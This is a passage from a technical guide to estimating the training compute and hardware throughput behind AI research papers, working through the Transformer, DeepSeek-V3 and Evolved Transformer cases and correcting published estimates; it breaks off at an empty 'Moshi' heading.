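The estimator then multiplies by three to include the backward pass, and by the number of tokens. With 25,000 tokens per batch and 300,000 steps, D is 7.5 billion and the corrected total is 9.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short formula gives almost the same answer:

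6 × 213 × 10⁶ × 7.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The mistake is easy to miss because Epoch AI's corresponding parameter count equals the published 213 million. This is a coincidence, since two errors nearly cancel. The narrow input width leaves about 53 million attention parameters out of the count, while counting three separate vocabulary tables adds about 54 million, although the model shares one table among all three uses. With the correct width and a single table, the total is 214 million.

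The batch size is also easy to double-count. Each batch contained 25,000 tokens in the source language and 25,000 in the target language. Half of the network processes the source text and the other half produces the translation, so one source token and one target token together use the whole network about once. The formula therefore takes 25,000 tokens per batch, and using all 50,000 would double the estimate.

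The corrected count implies a utilisation of 42% against the 9.5 TFLOP/s that Vaswani and colleagues assumed, or 37% against the chip's peak. Epoch AI's count implies about 27% of the peak. All of these figures are believable, so comparing the two methods would not have exposed the mistake. The comparison is better at catching large errors. For instance, if someone had counted all 50,000 tokens, the implied utilisation would have been 75% of the peak, suspiciously high for eight chips working together.

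The correction also affects the paper's total. By the operation count, the German and French versions of the largest model together took 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half of Barnett's total of 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the reported experiments. They exceed that total only if the estimate uses the paper's near-peak hardware rate.

### DeepSeek-V3

The earlier figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 comes from the basic formula, with the parameter and token counts in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The formula leaves out attention and gives 222 billion FLOP per token, while Zhao and colleagues put the full requirement at about 250 billion for 4,096-token sequences. Their estimate raises the total by 13%, to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

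The design of the model explains the gap. It has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each. For every earlier token, a head compares 192 numbers and then averages 128. A token has on average about 2,048 others before it in the sequence, so the extra arithmetic, including the backward pass, is:

3 × 61 × 128 × 2 × (192 + 128) × 2,048 ≈ 31 billion FLOP per token

Adding this to 222 billion gives 253 billion, very close to DeepSeek's figure. The T/(12d) shortcut gives an increase of only 5%, because it assumes a standard Transformer, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has unusually wide attention for its number of active parameters. Neither total seems to include the model's module for predicting an extra token, which would add about 4%, judging by its layer sizes.

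The hardware method starts from the 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips that DeepSeek reports for the main training stage. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s. At full utilisation, the chips would perform 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI's utilisation range of 30–50% gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 38.9% that Zhao and colleagues measured gives 3.7 × 10²⁴, the same as the corrected operation count.

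The exact match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods probably share an input. DeepSeek also reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours. So the company probably calculated its total from the training speed instead of adding up logged hours. Its utilisation figure also depends on training speed, so the two methods would agree even if restarts had taken extra time. The true total could be at most about 13% above the reported figure, because DeepSeek finished this stage in less than two months on 2,048 chips, or at most about 3.0 million GPU-hours.

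The estimator also has to choose the matching utilisation figure. Zhao and colleagues give a second value, 43.7%, which includes unused comparisons with later tokens. Using it would raise the estimate to 4.1 × 10²⁴. Both percentages refer to the chip's 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek ran most of its multiplications in an 8-bit format with twice the peak throughput. Combining the 8-bit peak with either percentage would double the estimate.

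After the main stage, DeepSeek trained the model to handle longer texts, using 1,000 steps on sequences of about 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on sequences of about 128,000, for a total of 126 billion tokens. The basic formula gives 2.8 × 10²² FLOP for this stage. Including attention gives 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly four times as much. The stage used less than 1% as many tokens as the main stage but 4.5% as many GPU-hours.

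Those 119,000 hours imply a utilisation of about 25%, well below the 39% of the main stage. The Beam developers saw a similar fall, from 21% to 13.7%, when they moved to sequences of 32,000 tokens, but their figures leave out attention, so the true fall may have been smaller. Including the long-text stage raises DeepSeek-V3's total only to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But for an innovation in handling long texts, such a stage could be the main experiment, and the basic formula would miss most of its compute.

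### How large the errors usually are

In the table, "too low" and "too high" describe the resulting estimate.

| Source of error | Direction | Usual size |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out attention, sequences of about 4,000 tokens | Too low | 10–25%; about 2% if tokens attend only within short documents |
| Leaving out attention, sequences of 32,000 tokens or more | Too low | Factor of 2 to 5 |
| Leaving out the output table | Too low | 8% at 900 million parameters; factor of 15 at 5 million |
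| Including a separate input table | Too high | Negligible for large models; up to a factor of 2 for very small ones |
| Using all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model | Too high | Factor of 18 for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Treating frozen layers as trainable | Too high | Factor of 1.5 to 3 for those layers |
| Leaving out recomputation, when every executed operation counts | Too low | Up to 25% |
| Leaving out extra prediction layers | Too low | 4–18% |
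| Counting source and target tokens separately in a translation model | Too high | Factor of 2 |
| Counting a multiply-and-add as one operation | Too low | Factor of 2 |
| Using peak throughput with no allowance for utilisation | Too high | Factor of 2 to 3 for large runs; up to 10 for unoptimised ones |
| Assuming 30–50% utilisation for unoptimised experiments | Too high | Factor of 3 to 5 if the true value is 10% |
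| Applying steady-state utilisation to hours that include restarts | Too high | About 15% |
| Using the peak for the wrong number format | Either | Factor of 2 or more |

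## Adding up the experiments a paper reports

Papers on new AI methods rarely list their training runs. A row in a results table can represent one run, fifteen runs or, if the researchers copied the result from another paper, none. Before adding up the compute, the estimator has to list each model that the researchers trained.

### Making the list

Runs can appear anywhere in a paper, so the estimator should read every table, figure and appendix, and look for experiments mentioned in passing. The list should give each run's model size, number of tokens, number of seeds (repeats that differ only in their random starting values) and starting checkpoint, if any. If a run continues from a checkpoint made earlier in the same project, its line should include only the additional tokens, because the earlier ones are already on the list.

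Counting results copied from other papers can cause the largest errors. In their main results table, Vaswani and colleagues list the training compute of seven earlier translation systems, which adds up to 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. They estimated these figures for comparison and did not train the systems. Including the figures would make the total for the Transformer paper about 100 times too high.

The same run can also appear twice. The Transformer's English-to-German base model is in the main results table and again in the table of variations. Averaging can also cause a miscount. Vaswani and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of each base model, which required one training run per model, whereas averaging five separately trained models would have required five.

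Repeating training with different random seeds multiplies the total compute. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) compared an improved design with the original at five sizes. Its table has ten rows, but each covers 10 to 15 training runs, for a total of 100 to 150.

When a paper omits a detail about an experiment, the best substitute is usually the corresponding detail from a similar experiment in the same paper. The next best source is published code. If the paper doesn't give a model's parameter count, Epoch AI suggests loading the code and counting the parameters directly. For older work, Epoch assumes 32-bit numbers, which were typical before 2019, and for its more speculative estimates it guesses the chip from the institution and the year. Estimators can also ask the researchers, as Barnett did for some of the innovations in his catalogue.

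Each value on the list should be marked as stated in the paper, derived from stated values by arithmetic, or guessed. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database similarly. "Confident" means a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of about 31. A language model can still be graded "confident" without a utilisation figure, but a missing number format may lower the grade. For example, MedBERT's developers reported that their medical model took one week on one V100 chip, but they didn't report the number format. The format could change the estimate fourfold, so Epoch AI cites MedBERT as an example of "likely".

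### The whole Transformer paper

Vaswani and colleagues' table of variations has 19 models at or near the base size of 65 million parameters, plus the large model. All 20 translate English into German. The French results add one base model and one large one, for a total of 20 base-sized runs and two large ones.

The base models trained for 100,000 steps with about 25,000 tokens per batch, so one run took:

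6 × 65 × 10⁶ × 25,000 × 100,000 ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Applying the same formula to every run, with 300,000 steps for the large models, gives:

| Runs | Number | Parameters (millions) | Source of the size | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, German | 1 | 65 | Stated | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Different number of attention heads | 4 | 65 each | Derived | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Smaller attention keys | 2 | 58, 60 | Stated | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
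| Fewer or more layers | 3 | 36, 50, 80 | Stated | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Narrower or wider model | 2 | 28, 168 | Stated | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Narrower or wider feed-forward layers | 2 | 53, 90 | Stated | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Different settings against overfitting | 4 | 65 each | Derived | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Learned word positions | 1 | 65 | Derived | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Base model, French | 1 | 62 | Derived from its smaller vocabulary | 9.3 × 10¹⁷ |
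| Large model, German | 1 | 213 | Stated | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large model, French | 1 | 208 | Derived from its smaller vocabulary | 9.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| **Total** | **22** | | | **3.9 × 10¹⁹** |

Barnett doesn't list the runs behind his figure of 4.0 × 10¹⁹, but counting the German base model twice, once for each table, would make this total match it.

The list leaves out one experiment because the paper doesn't give its training length. Vaswani and colleagues also trained two four-layer Transformers to analyse the grammar of English sentences, one on about 40,000 sentences and one on about 17 million. They kept most settings from the base translation model, so they probably also used its 100,000 steps and batch size. The models would have about 100 million and 117 million parameters, and training both would add 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 8%, to the total.

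That guess is probably too high, since at 25 words per sentence it would mean about 2,500 passes through the smaller set. Even so, it barely changes the total, so there is little point in refining it. Vaswani and colleagues also mention "a small number of experiments" to choose settings for this task. They give no count, so these runs belong with the unreported experiments.

### Why the hardware method gives nearly three times as much

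At the 9.5 TFLOP/s per chip that Vaswani and colleagues assumed, a base model's 12 hours on eight P100s come to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If all 20 base-sized runs took 12 hours each, they add up to 6.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two large runs add 4.6 × 10¹⁹, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The assumed speed is the doubtful input here, as it was for the large model alone. Dividing the operation counts by the hours gives about 4.0 TFLOP/s per chip for the large model and 2.8 for the base model. Smaller models tend to keep a chip less busy, but the hardware method assumes the same speed for both. Its estimate is therefore 2.4 times the operation count for a large run and 3.4 times for a base run.

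Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, later measured 6.7 TFLOP/s per P100 for the large Transformer with Google's internal profiler. Over 3.5 days, that gives 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is between the original hardware estimate of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and the 9.6 × 10¹⁸ obtained by counting operations.

So the assumed speed was about 40% too high, which explains part of the gap. Batch size may explain some of the rest. Patterson and colleagues give a batch of 32,768 tokens on eight chips, 31% more than the 25,000 that Vaswani and colleagues state. The larger batch would raise the operation count for the whole paper to 5.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A profiler may also count operations that the formula leaves out. For an estimate based on the model's own arithmetic, 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is still the best central figure, and 1.1 × 10²⁰ is close to an upper limit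 for these 22 runs.

### Where to spend the effort

The two large runs make up 9% of the list but 49% of the operations. Doubling the estimate for those two would therefore raise the paper's total by about half, while doubling it for the smallest model would raise the total by 1%. The wide variant, with 168 million parameters, took as much compute as the three models with different numbers of layers combined.

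It is therefore best to estimate every run roughly, sort the runs by FLOP and check the largest in detail. The estimator can stop when the remaining runs are too small to matter. Values that all the runs share, such as the batch size here, should also be checked in detail, because an error in one changes the total proportionally.

Large runs do not always account for most of the compute, and they did not in the fill-in-the-middle paper. In an automated search, thousands of small runs can use more compute than everything else combined. The best-known mistake in this kind of estimation arose from such a search.

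### The architecture search that outsiders misread

So and colleagues found their improved design by neural architecture search, in which software proposes variants of a model, trains them and builds on the best. Their search started from the Transformer and tried about 15,000 variants. Each trained for 60,000 steps at first, and only those that beat an average score continued, up to a total of 240,000 steps. More than 13,000 variants failed the first test, so the search took 979 million steps instead of the 3.6 billion needed to train every variant to the maximum.

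Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, wanted to know how much carbon such work emits. They had the number of steps and needed the time per step. For this they used the large Transformer, which had taken 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100s:

979 × 10⁶ × 84 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 274,120 hours on eight chips

"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" estimates that the architecture search for the Evolved Transformer would take 2.2 million GPU-hours. At average American emissions per unit of electricity, this would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including its fuel.

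But the search had used models of the base size, each on a single chip with only 4,096 tokens per step. A base model takes 12 hours for 100,000 steps on eight P100s, and one P100 can process a 4,096-token share of the batch in the same time. Patterson and colleagues therefore recalculated:

979 × 10⁶ × 12 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 117,500 hours on one chip

The original figure was 18.7 times too high in GPU-hours. Google had also run the search on its own AI chips, called TPUs, in an efficient data centre. Allowing for that brings the emissions down to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate. The correction breaks down like this:

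| Difference between the estimate and the real search | Factor in emissions | Factor in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Base model instead of the large one | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 4,096 tokens per step instead of 32,768 | 8 | 8 |
| TPUs, which do more work per watt | 3.3 | None |
| Lower overhead for cooling and power | 1.4 | None |
| **Combined** | **88** | **26** |

The 88-fold figure is thus right for emissions but should not be used to correct a compute estimate. The FLOP column follows from the parameter counts and batch sizes. Its combined factor is higher than the 18.7 for GPU-hours because the large model has 3.3 times as many parameters but takes only 2.3 times as long per step.

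The mistake was understandable. So and colleagues gave the model size, the batch size and the number of steps in three different sections of their paper. They also wrote that they could not find a "proxy task", a stand-in that takes less compute than the real task. They meant shortcuts such as training on part of the data, but a reader could easily conclude that the search used full-sized models. Patterson and colleagues, whose team included all three of the original researchers, agreed that the information was scattered and described the smaller set-up as a proxy task themselves.

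Comparing two rows of Strubell and colleagues' own table would have exposed the error. The second row for the same search lists 32,623 hours on one TPU, which is almost exactly right. Together, the rows imply that a TPU is 67 times as fast as a P100, but the ratio of the peak speeds that Patterson and colleagues list is only 2.4, and the corrected hours imply 3.6. Strubell and colleagues had no public figure for the TPU's power use, so they left its emissions blank, and the famous emissions figure came from the GPU row.

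Other writers then made the error much larger by mistaking the search's emissions for those of training one model, as Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) found in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. The mistake was easy to make because Strubell and colleagues' summary table lists the search under "Training one model (GPU)". Training a medium-sized version of the finished design emits about 2.4 kilograms, roughly 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes estimated for the search. The actual search used about 280 times as many operations as that training run.

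An estimator can avoid the original mistake by recording tokens instead of steps, since a step in one experiment may involve eight times as much text as a step in another. If a paper gives enough detail to calculate the time on two kinds of chip, the estimator can also check whether the implied difference in speed is possible.

### What the correction leaves out

The corrected figure is itself partly calculated. Patterson and colleagues list 200 chips for 6.8 days, or 1,360 chip-days, but So and colleagues say that the main search used 270 chips. At the published speed of 10 hours per 300,000 steps, 979 million steps would take the same 1,360 chip-days, so the total probably comes from that calculation and not from logs. *Primer* (2021), which describes a later architecture search, reports the search's total of 1,145.8 TPU-days, so outsiders don't have to work it out.

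At the measured speed of 24.8 TFLOP/s per chip, the search took 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Counting operations for models of 64 million parameters gives about half as much, 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Both figures cover only the main search. So and colleagues first ran six versions of the search method three times each to test whether their changes helped. Twelve of these 18 searches took about 446 million steps each, and three averaged 422 million. The paper gives no total for the other three, which started from random designs, so the list below assumes 422 million steps for each of them too. The list uses only operation counts and leaves out a few tuning runs.

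| Part of the Evolved Transformer paper | Amount of training | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main search | 979 million steps | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| 18 comparison searches | About 7.9 billion steps | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Retraining the best designs | 38 runs | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Final comparisons on eight GPUs | 100–150 runs | 5–8 × 10²⁰ |
| Final comparisons on 16 TPUs | 66 runs | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| **Total** | | **About 1.6 × 10²²** |

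All 19 searches in the paper would together have taken about 1.1 million hours on P100s, and the main search accounts for only a tenth of that. Strubell and colleagues estimated 2.2 million hours for the main search, which is 18.7 times too high but only about twice the total for all 19.

The comparison searches tested the search method, so they clearly count towards the compute used to develop it. Someone interested only in the resulting design could leave them out, which would reduce the total to about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

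## Estimating the throughput of the hardware used

In the main search for the Evolved Transformer, So and colleagues trained each candidate design on a single chip and kept 270 chips running at once. The same search would take one chip just under four years and 270 chips five days, but both would use the same number of FLOP, so an operation count does not show the difference in time. If hardware is limited, that difference could decide whether a team attempts the search.

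Estimating hardware throughput requires deciding which chips to count and which of several published peak throughput figures to use for each. Either choice can change the estimate by more than a factor of two.

### Which chips to count

Capacity can mean the chips in the largest single experiment, all the chips a team used at the same time, or all the chips it could have used. In the Evolved Transformer paper, the largest single training runs used 16 TPUs and the main search used 270. Google had more TPUs in total, but outsiders can only guess how many.

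If a hardware cap had limited the team to 16 of these chips, every training run in the paper would still have been possible, but the main search would have taken 85 days instead of five. So an estimator needs the number of chips used in the largest experiment to judge whether a team could have developed a method under a cap, and the total number in use at once to judge how much the cap would have slowed the team. If the cap applies to the chips an organisation owns, the number available to the team matters, because a company over the limit would break the cap however few chips its researchers used.

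These figures can differ widely. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) introduced PTD-P, a method for splitting large models among chips. The paper's largest test used 3,072 A100s on Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer. Selene had 560 machines with eight A100s each, or 4,480 chips, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

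Even a paper's largest experiment may use more hardware than was needed to develop its method. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper et al., 2022) tested a memory-saving technique called sequence parallelism on up to 512 A100s. Another test used 2,240 A100s to measure whether training eight copies of a model side by side would slow it down, and the time per step rose from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds. A team under a cap could have skipped that test and still developed the technique with about a quarter of the hardware.

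Barnett defines capacity in one place by the "available hardware" and in another by the hardware used in the paper's experiments. Most of the checkable entries seem to be based on the largest experiment. Using the largest experiment is a sensible default for questions about caps, with the number of chips in use at once as a second figure where the paper gives it.

### Which peak to use

A chip's specification sheet lists a different peak throughput for each number format, and often two for the same format. The table shows how much the choice of peak matters.

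| Choice | Example | Peaks (TFLOP/s) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit or tensor-core 16-bit | V100 | 15.7 or 125 | 8 |
| 16-bit without or with tensor cores | V100 | 31 or 125 | 4 |
| Dense or sparse | A100, 16-bit | 312 or 624 | 2 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit | H100 | 989 or 1,979 | 2 |
| PCIe or SXM version | H100, 16-bit | 756 or 989 | 1.3 |

Tensor cores are circuits that only multiply blocks of numbers. They work best when a model's dimensions suit them, for example when the dimensions are multiples of 8. Epoch AI suspects that many research models don't meet such conditions, and advises using the lower 16-bit peak or a lower utilisation for those models.

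The sparse rating assumes that half the values in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip them. Specification sheets mark it with an asterisk. Ordinary training doesn't have this pattern, so estimates should use the dense rating. The two are easy to confuse because the same number can be the sparse rating for one number format and the dense rating for another. For the H100, 1,979 teraFLOP/s is both the sparse 16-bit peak and the dense 8-bit peak. For the A100, 312 teraFLOP/s is both the dense 16-bit peak and the sparse peak for TF32, a format that Nvidia introduced to speed up 32-bit work.

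PCIe cards fit into the slots of ordinary servers and draw less power. SXM modules sit on a special board with faster connections between chips, and Epoch AI recommends assuming this version for models trained on a cluster. Peak throughput can also vary slightly within a version. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary et al., 2019), the paper that introduced tensor parallelism, reports 39 TFLOP/s on one V100, or 30% of its peak. The implied peak of about 130 TFLOP/s is above the standard V100's because the machines contained a slightly faster model of the chip.

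Even specialists can mix up versions of a chip. Denain and Wu rate the H800 at 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit training and 1,513 for 8-bit, but on these chips the 8-bit peak should be twice the 16-bit peak. The 989 figure fits the SXM version, while 1,513 fits the PCIe version of the H100. The matching 8-bit figure for an SXM chip is 1,979. *FP8-LM* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training with 8-bit numbers, confirms this for the H100 by reporting a measured 645 TFLOP/s at 32.6% utilisation, which implies that peak.

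The mistake has little effect on Denain and Wu's results. They used the 8-bit figure for only one model, MiniMax-M2. If the company trained it on SXM chips, Denain and Wu's estimate of its cost is 31% too high, which is small compared with the uncertainty from their utilisation range of 15% to 35%.

The dense 16-bit peak is the best common standard for comparing the hardware behind different innovations. Barnett's example of a cap also uses it, since 5,000 TFLOP/s equals 16 A100s only if each is counted at its dense 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s. An estimate of running time, though, has to use the same peak from which utilisation was calculated, as with DeepSeek-V3. For example, one 8-bit run in *FP8-LM* has a utilisation of 33% against the 8-bit peak and 65% against the 16-bit peak.

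### Decoding Barnett's entries

Barnett's table gives capacity as a single number, without the chips behind it. Dividing by the peaks of likely chips usually recovers them.

| Innovation | Entry (TFLOP/s) | Arithmetic that fits | Largest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 84.8 | 8 × 10.6 | 8 P100s |
| ZeRO | 50,000 | 400 × 125 | 400 V100s |
| Tensor parallelism | 64,000 | 512 × 125 | 512 V100s |
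| Breadth-first pipeline parallelism | 8,000 | 64 × 125 | 64 V100s |
| PTD-P | 479,232 | 1,536 × 312 or 3,072 × 156 | 3,072 A100s |
| Sequence parallelism | 349,440 | 1,120 × 312 or 2,240 × 156 | 2,240 A100s |
| Zero-bubble pipeline parallelism | 4,992 | 16 × 312 or 32 × 156 | 32 A100s |
| FlashAttention | 2,539.721 | 8 × 312 + 35.58 + 8.141 | 8 A100s |
| FP8-LM | 15,824 | 16 × 989 | 128 H100s |

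The first four entries are straightforward. *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (Lamy-Poirier, 2022), for instance, used eight machines with eight V100s each. The P100 figure is for 32-bit numbers. The chip's 16-bit peak is twice as high, so the Transformer's hardware capacity would be about 170 TFLOP/s by the common 16-bit standard.

The entries for PTD-P, sequence parallelism and zero-bubble pipeline parallelism each equal the full number of chips multiplied by 156 TFLOP/s. The PTD-P entry would also fit 1,536 A100s at 312 TFLOP/s, and Narayanan and colleagues did run one of their tests on exactly that number, but the shared pattern suggests that the entry uses 156. That figure is the A100's dense peak for TF32, though someone could also get it by halving 312 in the belief that 312 was a sparse rating. Either way, it is the wrong peak for these papers. Narayanan and colleagues trained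 with 16-bit arithmetic and state the peak as 312.

The reported results also rule out the lower peak figure of 479,232 TFLOP/s. In the largest test, the chips averaged 163 TFLOP/s each, for a total of 502,000 TFLOP/s, and actual throughput cannot exceed the peak. The correct peak for that test is 3,072 × 312, or about 958,000 TFLOP/s.

A factor of two in estimated throughput can determine whether hardware falls under a cap. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a schedule that keeps chips from waiting for one another, tested on up to 32 A100s. At 4,992 TFLOP/s, the 32 chips would fall just under Barnett's example cap of 5,000, but their 16-bit peak is 9,984, nearly twice the cap.

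The odd decimals in the FlashAttention entry come from adding different kinds of chip. Dao and colleagues trained models on eight A100s and also timed their method on an RTX 3090 (a gaming card) and a T4 (a small chip used mainly to run trained models). The entry matches the combined 16-bit peak of the eight A100s plus the 32-bit peaks of one RTX 3090 and one T4. The two extra chips add less than 2%, so they barely affect this total, but a total should not combine hardware from unrelated tests.

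An estimate based on the largest experiment may also leave some hardware out. Dao and colleagues used eight A100s in their largest experiment, but they had access to at least 16, because they used 80 GB A100s for one set of runs and 40 GB A100s for another.

### Checking the running time

An estimator who has both a FLOP total and a capacity can find out whether they make sense together:

running time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (capacity × utilisation)

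The capacity in this formula should cover the chips that the team kept busy, because the answer is how long they would have needed to run without a break. For Barnett's Transformer figures at 35% utilisation:

4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (84.8 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 1.35 million seconds, or 16 days

Twenty base-sized runs of 12 hours each and two large runs of 3.5 days each would have taken 17 days on Vaswani and colleagues' single machine. The FLOP total does not depend on these hours, so the agreement between the two is evidence that both are about right.

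Barnett gives both numbers for 15 innovations. At 35% utilisation, the computation for 13 of them would take between 12 hours and 46 days, which is believable for a research project. The table shows three of the 13, followed by the two exceptions.

| Innovation | FLOP | Capacity (TFLOP/s) | Running time at 30–35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 84.8 | 16–18 days |
| FlashAttention | 6.22 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 8–9 days |
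| Tensor parallelism | 6.98 × 10²² | 64,000 | 36–42 days |
| FP8-LM | 1.08 × 10²³ | 15,824 | 226–263 days |
| Context parallelism | 9.65 × 10²⁰ | 400,000 | About 2 hours |

**FP8-LM.** Eight months is too long for a paper that appeared in October 2023 and used cloud machines that Microsoft had introduced the same year. Either the FLOP total is too high or the capacity is too low. The FLOP total is easy to recount. Peng and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and one with 175 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. They trained each once with 16-bit and once with 8-bit numbers:

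2 × 6 × (7 × 100 + 13 × 100 + 175 × 40) × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

This is exactly Barnett's figure, so the capacity must be wrong. Peng and colleagues measured the largest model's speed on 128 H100s, running four copies in parallel on 32 chips each. The entry implies only 16 chips. Even their tests of the two smaller models used 32. With 128 chips, the running time falls to between 28 and 33 days. The 16 may come from the speed test of the middle model, which ran as 16 copies on two chips each, but this is a guess.

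**Context parallelism** spreads a very long text over many chips. Dividing the FLOP by the capacity gives two hours, which is too short for even a quick research project. The most likely explanation is that the capacity comes from a brief test on a large machine and the FLOP from longer training runs on a smaller one. Both numbers can then be correct, but the two hours is not a real running time.

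A calculated duration of several months or years suggests that some chips weren't counted, the FLOP total is too high, or the peak throughput is for the wrong number format. If the duration is only minutes or hours, that suggests some experiments were left out or the two numbers used in the calculation come from different experiments.

A plausible estimate can still be wrong, as **FlashAttention** shows. The paper reports that training the language model GPT-2 with its method took 2.7 days for the small version and 6.9 days for the medium version. The sum, 9.6 days, is close to the calculated time, but it leaves out four baselines trained with other software, which took 46.7 days, and two small models trained on longer texts, which took 6.6 days. All eight runs took 63 days in total.

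Barnett's FLOP total seems to count only two of the eight training runs. The small and medium models have 124 and 355 million parameters, and each saw about 210 billion tokens, so training one of each takes 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. All eight runs come to about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3.4 times Barnett's figure, assuming that the models for longer texts saw the same number of tokens. The eight runs would take about a month at 30–35% utilisation, but they took twice that because the baseline software used the chips inefficiently. Comparing Barnett's total with the hours in the paper reveals the omission, but judging only whether the total is plausible would not.

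For **tensor parallelism**, two differences happen to cancel. Shoeybi and colleagues report the training speed of their three GPT-2 models, and at that speed the training would have occupied all 512 chips for 12 days. They also trained three versions of BERT, a model for analysing text, and the largest was still training when they wrote the paper. If the BERT models used 512-token sequences, they needed about 2.7 times as many operations as the GPT-2 models, for a total of about 45 days.

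That is close to the calculated 36–42 days. But the short formula gives only 3.9 × 10²² FLOP for the six models, a little over half of Barnett's total, which may include smaller comparison runs. The largest GPT-2 model also reached a utilisation of only about 15%. The paper's reported speed of 15.1 PFLOP/s (15,100 TFLOP/s) is higher, at 24% of the peak, probably because it counts the operations used to recompute activations. The calculated time is still close because the high FLOP total lengthens it by about as much as the high utilisation shortens it.

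### When a paper does not name its hardware

Thirteen of Barnett's 36 entries have no capacity figure. An estimator can leave such gaps or fill them by guessing the chip, the number format and the number of chips.

Knowing which institution trained a model often narrows down which chip it used. Epoch AI would assume, for example, that Google used the current generation of its own TPUs. For large models that companies have trained since 2019, it suggests assuming 16-bit numbers, because companies have more reason to save money. Programmers have to turn on 16-bit switching in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, although Epoch AI's guide says it has been automatic since mid-2020. That date is therefore weak evidence of whether a small academic project used 16-bit numbers.

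If the institution gives no clue, Epoch AI offers average peaks by year, based on 35 publications. Applying them to papers that do name their chips gives an idea of the error:

| Paper | Actual peak per chip (TFLOP/s) | Average for the year (TFLOP/s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 (32-bit) | 10.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 times too low |
| Tensor parallelism, 2019 (16-bit) | 125 | 420 | 3.4 times too high |
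| PTD-P, 2021 (16-bit) | 312 | 366 | 1.2 times too high |

The 2019 average is higher than the peak throughput of a V100 or even an A100, which Nvidia released only in 2020. Google advertised 420 TFLOP/s for a TPU unit with four chips, so the average probably includes such a unit as one chip. For 2019 and 2020, choosing a specific chip, such as the V100, is safer than using the average.

The number of chips is much harder to guess than the type, because one team may use eight and another 3,000 of the same model in the same year. If the paper allows a FLOP estimate, the estimator can turn the running-time formula around:

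capacity = FLOP ÷ (running time × utilisation)

Barnett lists 6.55 × 10²² FLOP for fill-in-the-middle but no hardware capacity. If the experiments kept the chips busy for one to four months at 35% utilisation, the capacity was between 18,000 and 72,000 TFLOP/s, or 58 to 231 A100s. With utilisation between 20% and 50%, the range widens to between 13,000 and 126,000 TFLOP/s. These figures are averages over the project, and the largest single run may have used more or fewer chips. The running-time check cannot test the result, because the calculation already uses an assumed running time.

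The size of a team's cluster sets an upper limit on the throughput it used, though often a loose one. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, for example, have a combined peak of about 2 million TFLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, the full cluster would have taken less than three days to perform the 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP that Barnett lists for DeepSeek's multi-token prediction tests. A tenth of the cluster could have done the same work in a month, so we can't infer from the published total how much of the cluster DeepSeek used.

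## Estimating the experiments that were never reported

Because outsiders can't list the experiments a paper leaves out, they can only estimate total compute by multiplying the compute they have counted by a ratio from projects that disclosed their full compute. That ratio has to compare full compute with the same kind of compute they counted.

*IADR* (2026), a paper on neural networks that simulate how curved boundaries move, gives the numbers needed to see the difference. Each training run used one V100 chip.

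| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| One training run of the new model | 16 |
| All the training runs listed in the paper | 284 |
| The whole project | More than 2,900 |

The total-to-final ratio is about 180, but the total-to-reported ratio is only about 10 because most of the listed hours went into training other models for comparison. Multiplying all 284 listed hours by 180 would give 51,000 GPU-hours, about 18 times too many.

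The best records come from large models, and they usually give only the total-to-final ratio. One project's logs are detailed enough to give both.

### Moshi

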